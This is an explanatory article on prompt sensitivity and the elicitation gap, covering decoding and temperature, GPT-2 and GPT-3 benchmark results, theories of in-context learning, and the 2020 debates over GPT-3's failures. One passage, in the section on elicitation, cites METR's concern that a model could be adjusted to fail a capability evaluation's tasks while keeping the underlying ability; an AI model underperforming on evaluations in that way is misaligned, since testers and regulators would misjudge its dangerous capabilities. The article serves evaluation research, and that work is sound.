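# Prompt sensitivity and the discovery that language model capabilities are hard to elicit

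## How a language model is prompted, sampled and tested

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a language model's score on the same task when the prompt (the text given to the model) changes. It drew wide attention after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. Over the next two years, people found that GPT-3 and its successors could do tasks that the models had failed in earlier tests. They got these results by wording the prompt better, choosing differently among the model's possible outputs, having the model write out its reasoning, or connecting it to simple tools. This work is usually called elicitation.

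The finding matters for safety because AI companies and government bodies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and use the results to decide what precautions a model needs. If a model fails such a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. Some of GPT-3's early users argued that an output can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Judging that argument requires knowing something about how a model turns a prompt into text.

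### From tokens to text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with its own number. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and adds longer tokens by merging sequences that often occur together, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model receives each token's number rather than its letters, which makes spelling puzzles and some arithmetic harder.

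Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely each one is to come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

The model outputs only probabilities for the next token. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the output is finished. The prompt is the text present at the start.

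Most decoding procedures have a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and as the temperature falls toward 0 the likeliest token takes everything. Suppose the prompt is "7 times 8 is" and the model considers only four continuations (the figures are invented):

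| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 60% | 85.6% | 100% |
| 54 | 20% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 63 | 12% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 48 | 8% | 1.5% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the answer is right every time. At temperature 1 it is wrong in about 40 runs out of 100, so a tester who runs the question once could easily record a failure. If the top two rows were swapped, so that 54 had 60% and 56 had 20%, temperature 0 would give the wrong answer every time, while temperature 1 would give the right one in a fifth of the runs. The model is the same across the columns, so a report that it "got it wrong" means little without the temperature and the number of tries.

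Sampling is more likely to introduce an error in a longer answer. If an answer takes ten tokens and the model assigns the right token a 90% probability at each step, sampling at temperature 1 produces the whole answer correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At temperature 0, the same model is right every time because it always picks the most likely token.

Other decoding rules include top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most likely tokens before drawing one, and procedures that produce several complete answers and keep the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. OpenAI told readers of *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of GPT-2, to expect a few tries before getting a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. Even a temperature of 0 does not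 make a long test repeatable in practice. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in an example protocol for such evaluations that it had found success on a task can vary a great deal between identical runs at that setting.

### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

The model calculates the probabilities from the input tokens using adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. To set the weights, a training program shows the model a piece of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-2 this way on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages.

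A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. If the prompt is a question, the model may continue with an answer, but it may also continue with another question, because the web contains many lists of questions. To get a base model to do a task, the user has to write a text that would naturally continue with the completed task.

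Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They wrote that fine-tuning had been the most common approach in the preceding years and that it typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

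### Testing before 2020

The standard test of that period was a benchmark such as *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English tasks taken from existing datasets. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had a training set, ranging from 634 to 393,000 examples, and a separate test set. Researchers trained a system on the training data, ran it on the test data and uploaded the outputs to a website, which scored each task and ranked the system by its average score.

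Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), for example, made a separate copy of Google's BERT model for every task. They added one new layer of weights to each copy, which converted the model's internal representation of the input into a score for each possible label. They then trained the whole copy, including the new layer, for three passes through the task's examples. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the input was the two sentences with a separator between them, without a question or any description of the task or labels. The model had to learn what the task was and what the labels meant from the training examples.

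So there was no prompt to word well or badly. BERT could not be tested on a task before fine-tuning, because the new layer started with no useful weights. Devlin and colleagues also noted that the vector this layer read was not a meaningful representation of the sentence until fine-tuning. A fairly natural reading of a low score was that this model, with this method, had not learned the task from this many examples.

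Researchers still worked to raise the scores. For each GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and kept the one that did best on a set of development examples. Training the larger version of BERT sometimes went wrong on the small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run. BERT's official GLUE score was 80.5, against 72.8 for the earlier OpenAI model, GPT. Researchers treated this tuning as part of building the system, though one could also call it elicitation by training. The leaderboard showed readers a single average.

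People took the test under different conditions from models. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave non-expert workers brief instructions and 20 examples per task, and the workers averaged 87.1. The best system at the time averaged 83.9 after training on the task datasets. When Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's training data to an amount closer to what the workers had seen, it performed poorly. Training was then the only established way to convey a task to a model, while people could follow instructions.

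### GPT-2 and "TL;DR:"

Radford and colleagues tried stating the task in the text given to the model. They pointed out that a system fine-tuned for one task learns the probability of an output given an input, while a general system needs the probability of an output given both an input and a task. They expected a base model to have learned some tasks already, because web pages contain examples of them. An English article might quote a politician in French and then translate the quotation, so a model has to do a little translating to predict the article well. They therefore tested GPT-2 on a range of tasks zero-shot, which for them meant with no training on the task.

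To test GPT-2 on summarization, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles. The letters stand for "too long; didn't read", and internet users put them before a short version of a long post. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens using top-k sampling with k = 2, and the researchers took the first three sentences as the summary. They scored it with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Averaged over three versions of ROUGE, GPT-2 scored 21.4 with "TL;DR:" and 15.0 without it, on the same articles and with the same weights.

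A few characters of text had got the model to do a task that nobody had trained it to do. The summaries were not good, though. Picking three sentences from the article at random scored 21.0, and taking its first three sentences scored 31.6, close to the 32.8 of the best system trained to summarise. GPT-2's output looked like a summary but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. The experiment supports the claim that wording affects which task a model performs, but it is weak evidence that GPT-2 had any real skill at summarising.

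Another result in the same paper was stronger evidence of this, although it had less to do with wording. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 got 52.7% right. Most of its errors were words that could plausibly continue the sentence but not end it, and nothing in the input indicated that the missing word was the last one. When the researchers added a filter that ruled out stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), accuracy rose to 63.2%. This small change in decoding took GPT-2 from well below the previous record of 59.2% to above it. The table in OpenAI's announcement gave only the higher figure.

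### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

From here on, elicitation means getting a model to show an ability through prompting, sampling, tools or further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, defines it similarly. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the aim as to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, and its methods include better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. "Unlock" suggests that the model already had the ability, while "enhance" can include supplying part of it from outside, such as by giving the model a calculator to do sums.

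A latent capability is an ability that a model can show under some method of elicitation but has not shown in the tests used so far. The term is relative to those tests. For example, GPT-2's limited ability to summarise was latent until someone used "TL;DR:" as a prompt.

The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performed on a test and how well it would perform if testers made more or better efforts to elicit its abilities. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because testers could always try something else, but a second, more determined attempt gives a minimum. METR (2024) made such an attempt with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on 195 tasks such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering research questions. The model worked inside a scaffold, a program that feeds it prompts, runs commands for it and passes the results back. The GPT-4 base model,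 with a worked demonstration in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. A version that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions and act as an assistant succeeded on 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools, changed the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the success rate to 38%.

The last gain was not statistically significant, and METR took it as tentative evidence that large improvements are hard to find once a model has been competently trained. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and expected that more work would have raised its 5% score. The earlier gain from 5% to 30% therefore reflects both OpenAI's further training and poor prompting of the base model, in unknown proportions.

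A test score can conflate three questions: what the model did, what it could have done with the same weights if prompted differently, and what it could do after more training. On summaries, GPT-2 scored 15.0 without a hint. With one, it could reach at least 21.4, and perhaps more with a hint that nobody tried. Radford and colleagues wrote that they did not know how high it could score after fine-tuning. The pre-2020 benchmarks mostly measured performance after training. A quick trial of a prompt measures only what the model did, but people often report the result as if it settled what the model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that without an account of the elicitation, a claim about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

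Which question matters depends on who will have the model. A company that offers a model only through its own website needs to know what users might get out of it by trying many prompts. If the weights are public, or a thief copies them, other people can fine-tune the model, so its performance after more training is part of the risk. METR (2024) gave both reasons in its elicitation guidelines for testing more than the model "exactly as-is", and added a third, that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail an evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

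## GPT-3 and the tasks it performed from examples in the prompt

A few characters of text could get GPT-2, a base model, to attempt a task, but it did most of those tasks badly. In May 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, by putting descriptions and worked examples of each task in the prompt. They called this in-context learning, meaning that the model performs a task from what the prompt contains, without any change to its weights.

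They also trained seven smaller models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on the same amount of text (300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages). This let them check whether the effect of examples depended on model size.

### How the prompts were laid out

Brown and colleagues tested the models on each task under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt described the task in ordinary language without examples. A one-shot prompt added one example. A few-shot prompt included as many as would fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. The researchers warned that the zero-shot condition was sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person may need an example to see what form the answer should take.

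One of their tasks was to restore a word whose letters had moved round in a circle. In miniature, a few-shot prompt for it looks like this (the first line is theirs, and the other two follow its pattern):

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
jectob = object
ionquest =
```

A model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "question". The real prompts for this task had 100 examples. For some tasks, the researchers also put an instruction above the examples.

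On multiple-choice tasks, the researchers computed the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each option and counted the highest as its choice, rather than having it write an answer. Where they could, they also tried several numbers of examples on a development set and used the best number for the final test. The few-shot scores therefore reflect some effort to elicit the model's abilities.

### Scores with and without examples

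The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the full GPT-3 on some of the tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
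| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Restoring rotated words | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |

GPT-3 had to answer the knowledge questions without looking anything up. Its few-shot score on TriviaQA beat the best fine-tuned model under the same restriction (60.5%) and also a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents (68.0%). On WebQuestions the examples nearly tripled the score, so a tester who had tried only the zero-shot prompt would have missed well over half of what GPT-3 could answer. An example about one question does not usually contain the answer to another, so most of the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge already in the weights. Brown and colleagues suggested that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

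Brown and colleagues turned LAMBADA into a fill-in-the-blank exercise, so that the prompt contained the hint GPT-2 had lacked. Each example passage ended in a blank, an arrow and the missing word. GPT-3 scored 86.4% this way, while the previous record was 68.0%. With only one example, models of every size scored lower than they did with the plain zero-shot passage. The researchers thought the models might need several examples to recognise the pattern. A bug had left many LAMBADA passages in the training data, but GPT-3's score on the passages that were certainly not in that data was within half a point of its score on the full set.

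For arithmetic, the prompts asked questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" and the answer had to be exactly right. Few-shot accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer:

| Digits in each number | Addition and subtraction, few-shot |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% and 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% and 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% |

GPT-3 might have memorised sums from the web, so the researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. Many of the wrong answers also contained slips such as a forgotten carry, which are more likely to come from unreliable calculation than from failed recall. So GPT-3 probably had some procedure for addition. The scores alone do not show how good that procedure was, because they also depend on how the prompt presents the numbers.

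### Larger models gained more from examples

Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. Each cell in the next table gives the zero-shot score followed by the few-shot score.

| Weights | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | Two-digit addition | Rotated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 → 7.0 | 42.7 → 22.0 | 0.7 → 2.0 | 0.6 → 4.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 → 32.1 | 63.6 → 57.0 | 0.9 → 4.5 | 0.0 → 14.5 |
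| 13 billion | 41.8 → 57.5 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 15.4 → 55.5 | 2.6 → 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 → 71.2 | 76.2 → 86.4 | 76.9 → 100 | 3.7 → 37.9 |

The trend is clearest on rotated words, where the examples added 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. On LAMBADA, the examples made the smallest model much worse and the largest much better. The trend did not hold on TriviaQA, where the gain was larger at 13 billion weights than at 175 billion, or on two-digit addition, where the largest model had no room left to improve.

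A poor prompt can therefore hide more of a model's ability as models grow. Someone who tested all eight models zero-shot on the rotated words would have concluded that size made almost no difference.

*Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter*, a note on the Alignment Forum, took the faster rise of few-shot scores as suggestive evidence that training pushes larger models towards "general reasoning abilities". A more modest explanation, that larger models are better at recognising which task the examples illustrate, would produce the same pattern.

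### Low scores that better prompts raised

GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4% with 32 examples, compared with 50% for guessing and 69.6% for a fine-tuned BERT. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings and formulations, and none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They suggested this was because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, while models like BERT use the words on both sides of a position.

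Users later got GPT-3 above 70% on Word in Context by changing the prompt. Trying many prompts will sometimes produce a lucky score, but luck is unlikely to explain a 20-point gain on a test with hundreds of questions. GPT-3 could make such comparisons, though its left-to-right design may still make them harder. A reader of the original result could easily have believed that the design made them impossible.

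In the full table of results, GPT-3's zero-shot score on the same task, Word in Context, is 0%, although each question has only two possible answers. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the 0% must come from the format or the scoring. Word in Context is one of eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. GPT-3 averaged 58.2 on SuperGLUE zero-shot and 68.9 one-shot. Replacing the 0% with 50% would raise the zero-shot average to about 64.5, so more than half of the apparent benefit of the first example comes from this one score.

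Arithmetic scores also depended on how numbers were written in the prompt. Users reported that GPT-3 did far better when large numbers had commas. The likely reason is that a number such as 65360 may be split into tokens at an awkward place, so that the thousands in one number do not line up with the thousands in the next. A comma forces a split at the same place every time. Other users got better answers by working through sums with the model in a dialogue. The 9–10% score on five-digit problems was therefore partly due to the missing commas.

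### French to English without examples

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, looked more closely at GPT-3's low zero-shot score on French-to-English translation. In the original tests, the full GPT-3 had scored 21.2 BLEU with no examples, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

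Reynolds and McDonell had a small budget and used two smaller GPT-3 models, which they identified as the ones with 6.7 and 13 billion weights. They reran the original prompts and compared them with a very plain one: the label "French:" and the sentence, then the label "English:" on the next line. These are the scores for the larger of the two models:

| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples | 64 examples |
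|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original format, OpenAI's scores | 22.4 | 31.4 | – | 38.3 |
| Original format, rerun | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 | – |
| Plain labels | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 | – |

The plain labels with no examples scored higher than the original format with ten. With the plain labels, this smaller model also scored well above the full GPT-3 with no examples, although slight differences in scoring make that comparison approximate. Adding ten examples to the plain labels raised the score by a tenth of a point.

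When the model failed at zero-shot translation, it often had not attempted to translate at all. Given the original prompt, it might continue with another French sentence or print a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. BLEU averages these outputs with real attempts at translation, so a low score does not show whether the model translated badly or did not translate. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that benchmarks report scores both with and without these cases. They predicted that removing them would bring the zero-shot and 64-example scores close together, but did not test this.

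Adding one example to the plain prompt made the translations worse. Judging from the outputs, the model seemed to continue the example and the new sentence as one story, so content from the example ended up in the translation. The order and format of examples also affected GPT-3's scores on many other tasks.

Some of the numbers fit less well with the paper's argument. On the smaller model, the plain labels without examples scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for ten examples in the original format, though a prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator" reached 26.5. OpenAI's score with 64 examples was the highest of all. OpenAI had published figures for four of the reruns across the two models. Three came out 3.7 to 9.8 points lower than OpenAI's figures and the fourth slightly higher, which suggests that the models, the prompts or the scoring differed. The experiment is good evidence that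 the original zero-shot scores were much too low, but it covers only one pair of languages and doesn't establish how much a large number of examples can add.

### Do examples teach a task or point to one?

The title of the GPT-3 paper calls language models "few-shot learners". Reynolds and McDonell thought this was often the wrong description, because the examples mainly serve to locate a task the model already learned in training. Ten pairs of translated sentences are far too few to teach anyone French, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the model's weights. A good description of the task can therefore serve the same purpose as the examples.

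If the examples in a prompt only show the model which task to do, a good few-shot score shows an ability the model already had. If they teach the model the task, the tester supplied part of the ability, and someone without those examples might be unable to get the same performance.

Brown and colleagues had left the question open. They described a range of possibilities, from recognising a task seen in the same form in the training data, through adapting to a new format or style, to learning a skill from scratch. They placed translation near the recognition end. They thought GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words from the examples in the prompt, because such puzzles are rare in ordinary text and it could hardly do them without examples.

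The translation results weaken that second reason, since a very low zero-shot score may only mean that the prompt failed to convey the task. Unscrambling also draws on knowledge of English words, which certainly came from training. Even with 100 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got only 0.44% right on another of the puzzles, spelling a reversed word forwards. A person would understand the task after two or three examples, but GPT-3 receives tokens rather than letters, however many examples it sees.

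A single prompt can also both teach GPT-3 something new and draw on an ability it already has. The researchers told GPT-3 that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument and asked for a sentence using the word. It wrote about getting one as a gift from an uncle and playing it at home. The researchers had invented the word, so its meaning could only have come from the prompt, but GPT-3 could already write sentences about instruments.

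Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) put the pointing view into mathematics in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They supposed that every training document has a hidden concept θ, such as its topic and format, and that a model has to infer the concept to predict the next token well. The prediction is then an average over concepts, each weighted by how probable the prompt makes it:

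p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ.

Suppose there are only two concepts, "French followed by its English translation" and "French followed by more French", and that a bare prompt gives translation a probability of 30% (the figures are invented). If each example is ten times as likely under the translation concept, one example raises that probability to 81% and a second raises it to 98%, so later examples add little. In this toy case, the examples change only the second factor in the formula, the probability that the model is translating at all, and not the first, its skill at translating.

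Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such a predictor can infer the right concept from examples even though a list of examples looks unlike any training document. They also trained small models on artificial text built from a mixture of concepts. These models showed in-context learning, but it failed when the prompts used concepts absent from training. This supports the pointing view for models trained on that kind of artificial text, but extending it to models trained on natural text requires assuming that natural text has the same structure.

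In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and other models on prompts whose examples had randomly assigned labels, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy dropped only a little and stayed well above the level without examples. It should have dropped sharply if the models were learning the task from the examples. The examples still helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer, which a model needs in order to recognise a task it can already do.

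Random labels are a fairly gentle test, because about half of them are still right when there are only two options. Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label instead in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Small models mostly ignored the reversal and still labelled good reviews positive, while large models increasingly gave the reversed answers. Large models could also learn from labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated recognising a task from learning a new mapping from inputs to labels. Models of modest size could recognise a task, and more examples improved this little. The ability to learn a new mapping grew with both model size and the number of examples.

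These results are hard to reconcile with the view that examples only point a model to a task it already knows, at least for large models. Defenders of that view could reply that the model picked up the concept "apply the usual labels in reverse" in training. They may be right, but if every rule a model can follow counts as a task it already knew, their view no longer makes different predictions from the view that models learn new tasks from the prompt.

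De Wynter (2025) argued in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning. His experiments controlled for memorisation and prompt wording. As the number of examples grew, accuracy depended less on the model and the prompt style. But the models generalised poorly when test inputs differed from the examples, and their accuracy varied widely between tasks with a similar formal structure. These results suggest that models do learn from the examples, but often learn a regularity of the particular prompt rather than the general rule the tester intended.

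## The dispute over GPT-3's failures in summer 2020

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving a limited group of outside users access to GPT-3, and within weeks many of them were posting their conversations with it online. Some posts showed GPT-3 failing questions that a child could answer, while others showed it getting similar questions right after someone rewrote the prompt. People who kept seeing rewritten prompts fix failures began to argue that a failure proves very little about what the model can do.

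### Lacker's question-and-answer test

Critics often linked to *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020), in which Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, tested the model with the prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering. The prompt had five factual questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, each with a correct answer in a full sentence. Lacker added his own questions below them.

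GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. It got four of five weight comparisons right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Then Lacker tried questions that nobody would normally ask. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense or that it didn't know the answer.

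The prompt made such replies likely. All five of its questions had real answers, and a base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so the most probable text after each new question was another confident answer. Even the false presidents fit this explanation. Lacker noticed that all were leading political figures of the right period with some authority over American territory, and he called them good guesses, in a sense. He also warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and noted that his own contained no examples of nonsense questions.

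### "Yo be real"

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied to Lacker on Twitter with a different prompt. It began with a short introduction describing a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. The prompt also included two nonsense questions, each followed by that reply. GPT-3 then output "yo be real" in response to nonsense questions from Lacker's list.

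Cammarata had not tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky. Arram Sabeti, another early user, checked this in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He wrote a longer prompt with more examples of both kinds of question and ran 51 new questions at temperature 0. He recorded whether GPT-3 treated each question as sensible or as nonsense, and ignored factual errors in its answers.

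| Type of question | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Questions about physically impossible acts | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible questions with no knowable answer | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | 14 of 15 |

The perfect score in the top row counts one answer that GPT-3 got right only after Sabeti changed his prompt. When he asked how a computer hard drive works, GPT-3 first answered "yo be real". He realised that every example in his prompt beginning with "How" was nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a proper answer. He then rewrote the prompt's nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight. For example, it rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, apparently because the prompt contained a nonsense question about rainbows and Hawaii.

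Sabeti also looked at the probabilities behind one reply. Asked about bonks in a quoit with Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of 36% and "A", which led to "A quoit has two bonks", 17.5%. At temperature 0 the reply is always "yo be real", but at temperature 1 only about a third of runs would start with "yo".

So Lacker's test had not shown that GPT-3 was unable to tell sense from nonsense, but the rewritten questions suggested that it might be partly sorting familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested that possibility in June 2022, when a newer version of GPT-3 was available. He was responding to a similar prompt in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a post by the LessWrong user rictic. Davis (2022) added "I don't know" as a third permitted reply, included an example of each kind of reply, and published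 every question he asked with that prompt.

GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It responded "I don't know" to many easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. From a very small sample, Davis judged that it was probably better than chance at telling the three categories apart, but "certainly not reliable".

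Other users in the *Contra Hofstadter* discussion got similar refusals. One user blamed the sampling, so he or she had GPT-3 generate 20 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. This replaced many of the refusals and unfounded answers with sensible statements that there was no record of the matter. However, GPT-3 now answered "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, and it apparently made up names for President Harding's great-grandparents.

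### Gwern's argument

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had spent June 2020 getting GPT-3 to produce poems and parodies, drew a general rule from the experience, which he made a heading on his page about GPT-3: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence" (Gwern, 2020). He also posted the rule on Twitter, and by 18 July a commenter had copied it into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion of his experiments. He wrote that many times, when someone showed him a failure, he had found that the prompt or the settings were at fault. He thought a tester should ask whether any prompt works, and that trying one bad prompt isn't enough to tell.

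He compared GPT-3 to a child taking an IQ test. A psychologist has to build rapport with the child and check whether the child is frightened, bored or not a native speaker. A child who dislikes the examiner can easily fail on purpose, but nobody gets a very high score by accident. He also compared GPT-3 to people answering surveys, in which about 4% may agree that lizard people rule the earth, and some report having had a fatal heart attack. Researchers attribute such answers to jokes, carelessness or confusion rather than low intelligence.

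Gwern traced most of GPT-3's errors to four causes:

- The model could take in too little text at once.
- The user had not worked on the prompt enough.
- The division of text into tokens hid letters or digits that the task depended on.
- Random sampling had picked a wrong continuation although the model gave the right one a good probability.

He wanted critics to rule these out before claiming that language models could never do something. He wanted them to check whether the settings suited the task, try several approaches, and read the failed outputs to see where they went wrong. If a question about a horse's eyes produces a knock-knock joke, for example, GPT-3 is probably treating the prompt as the start of a joke, and the output is weak evidence of how well it can answer questions about horses.

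Gwern did accept that GPT-3 failed at some tasks. When he tested it on parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), the probabilities of the two possible answers stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added, so he saw no sign that the model was learning the task. He also never got it to write a new version of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", because it reproduced parts of the original under every setting. The parity result is better evidence of a missing ability than a few wrong answers would be, because the model showed almost no preference for the right answer, but the result applies only to the prompts he tried.

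Like Gwern, Sabeti argued that a success proves GPT-3 can do a task, but a failure never proves that it can't, because a small change to the prompt may work much better. He illustrated this in *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) by giving GPT-3 the title and author of an invented story, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and changing only the line above them. One version introduced "an award winning short story", another "a short story", a third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and a fourth named a place the story supposedly came from. He collected five story openings for each version, using the same settings.

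The award-winning prompt produced a story in which a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". The fourth prompt produced one in which children run home to tell their parents about something in the ground, and the parents call scientists. Sabeti had ranked the four lines in advance and thought the results matched his ranking. A base model should behave this way, since good prose is more likely to follow a line about a prize. But Sabeti was the only judge and knew which prompt had produced which story, and five openings per prompt is a small sample. He also left out 4 of his 24 outputs because they were not stories.

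### Marcus and Davis's commonsense questions

Davis and Gary Marcus published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review on 22 August 2020. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, was a long-standing critic of this kind of AI. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3 despite repeated requests, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Most prompts described the start of an everyday situation and left GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that the model learns correlations between words and nothing about the world.

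They also published every run. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, listed 157 runs of about 80 different prompts, nearly all at both temperature 0 and the settings Summers-Stay preferred, which included a temperature of 0.7. They marked 71 runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The two runs of a prompt often disagreed:

| Situation | Temperature 0 | Summers-Stay's settings |
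|---|---|---|
| Bleach in cranberry juice | "You are in the hospital now" (success) | "It tastes OK" (flawed) |
| Table too wide for a doorway | Saw the door in half (failure) | Take the table apart (success) |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | The butt gets stuck in the glass (success) | A digression about a cremation company (failure) |
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | "You are now dead" (failure) | The drinker's brother looks alarmed (failure) |

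The magazine essay presented six failures, including the sawn door and the cremation company. GPT-3 had succeeded on both prompts at the other setting, but readers could learn this only by following the link to the full record. Some of the marking was also debatable. In one prompt, a diner was trying to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, even though the prompt itself described unrealistic behaviour.

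In the essay, Marcus and Davis also answered Gwern and others' argument. They had got GPT-3 to answer the grape juice question correctly by first explaining that some mixtures have serious consequences and others are fine, then asking whether this one was safe or dangerous. They objected that a user has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will produce the right answer. They also denied that one successful wording shows that GPT-3 has the knowledge and reasoning to answer the question. They had a good case on this example, because guessing between two options would be right half the time.

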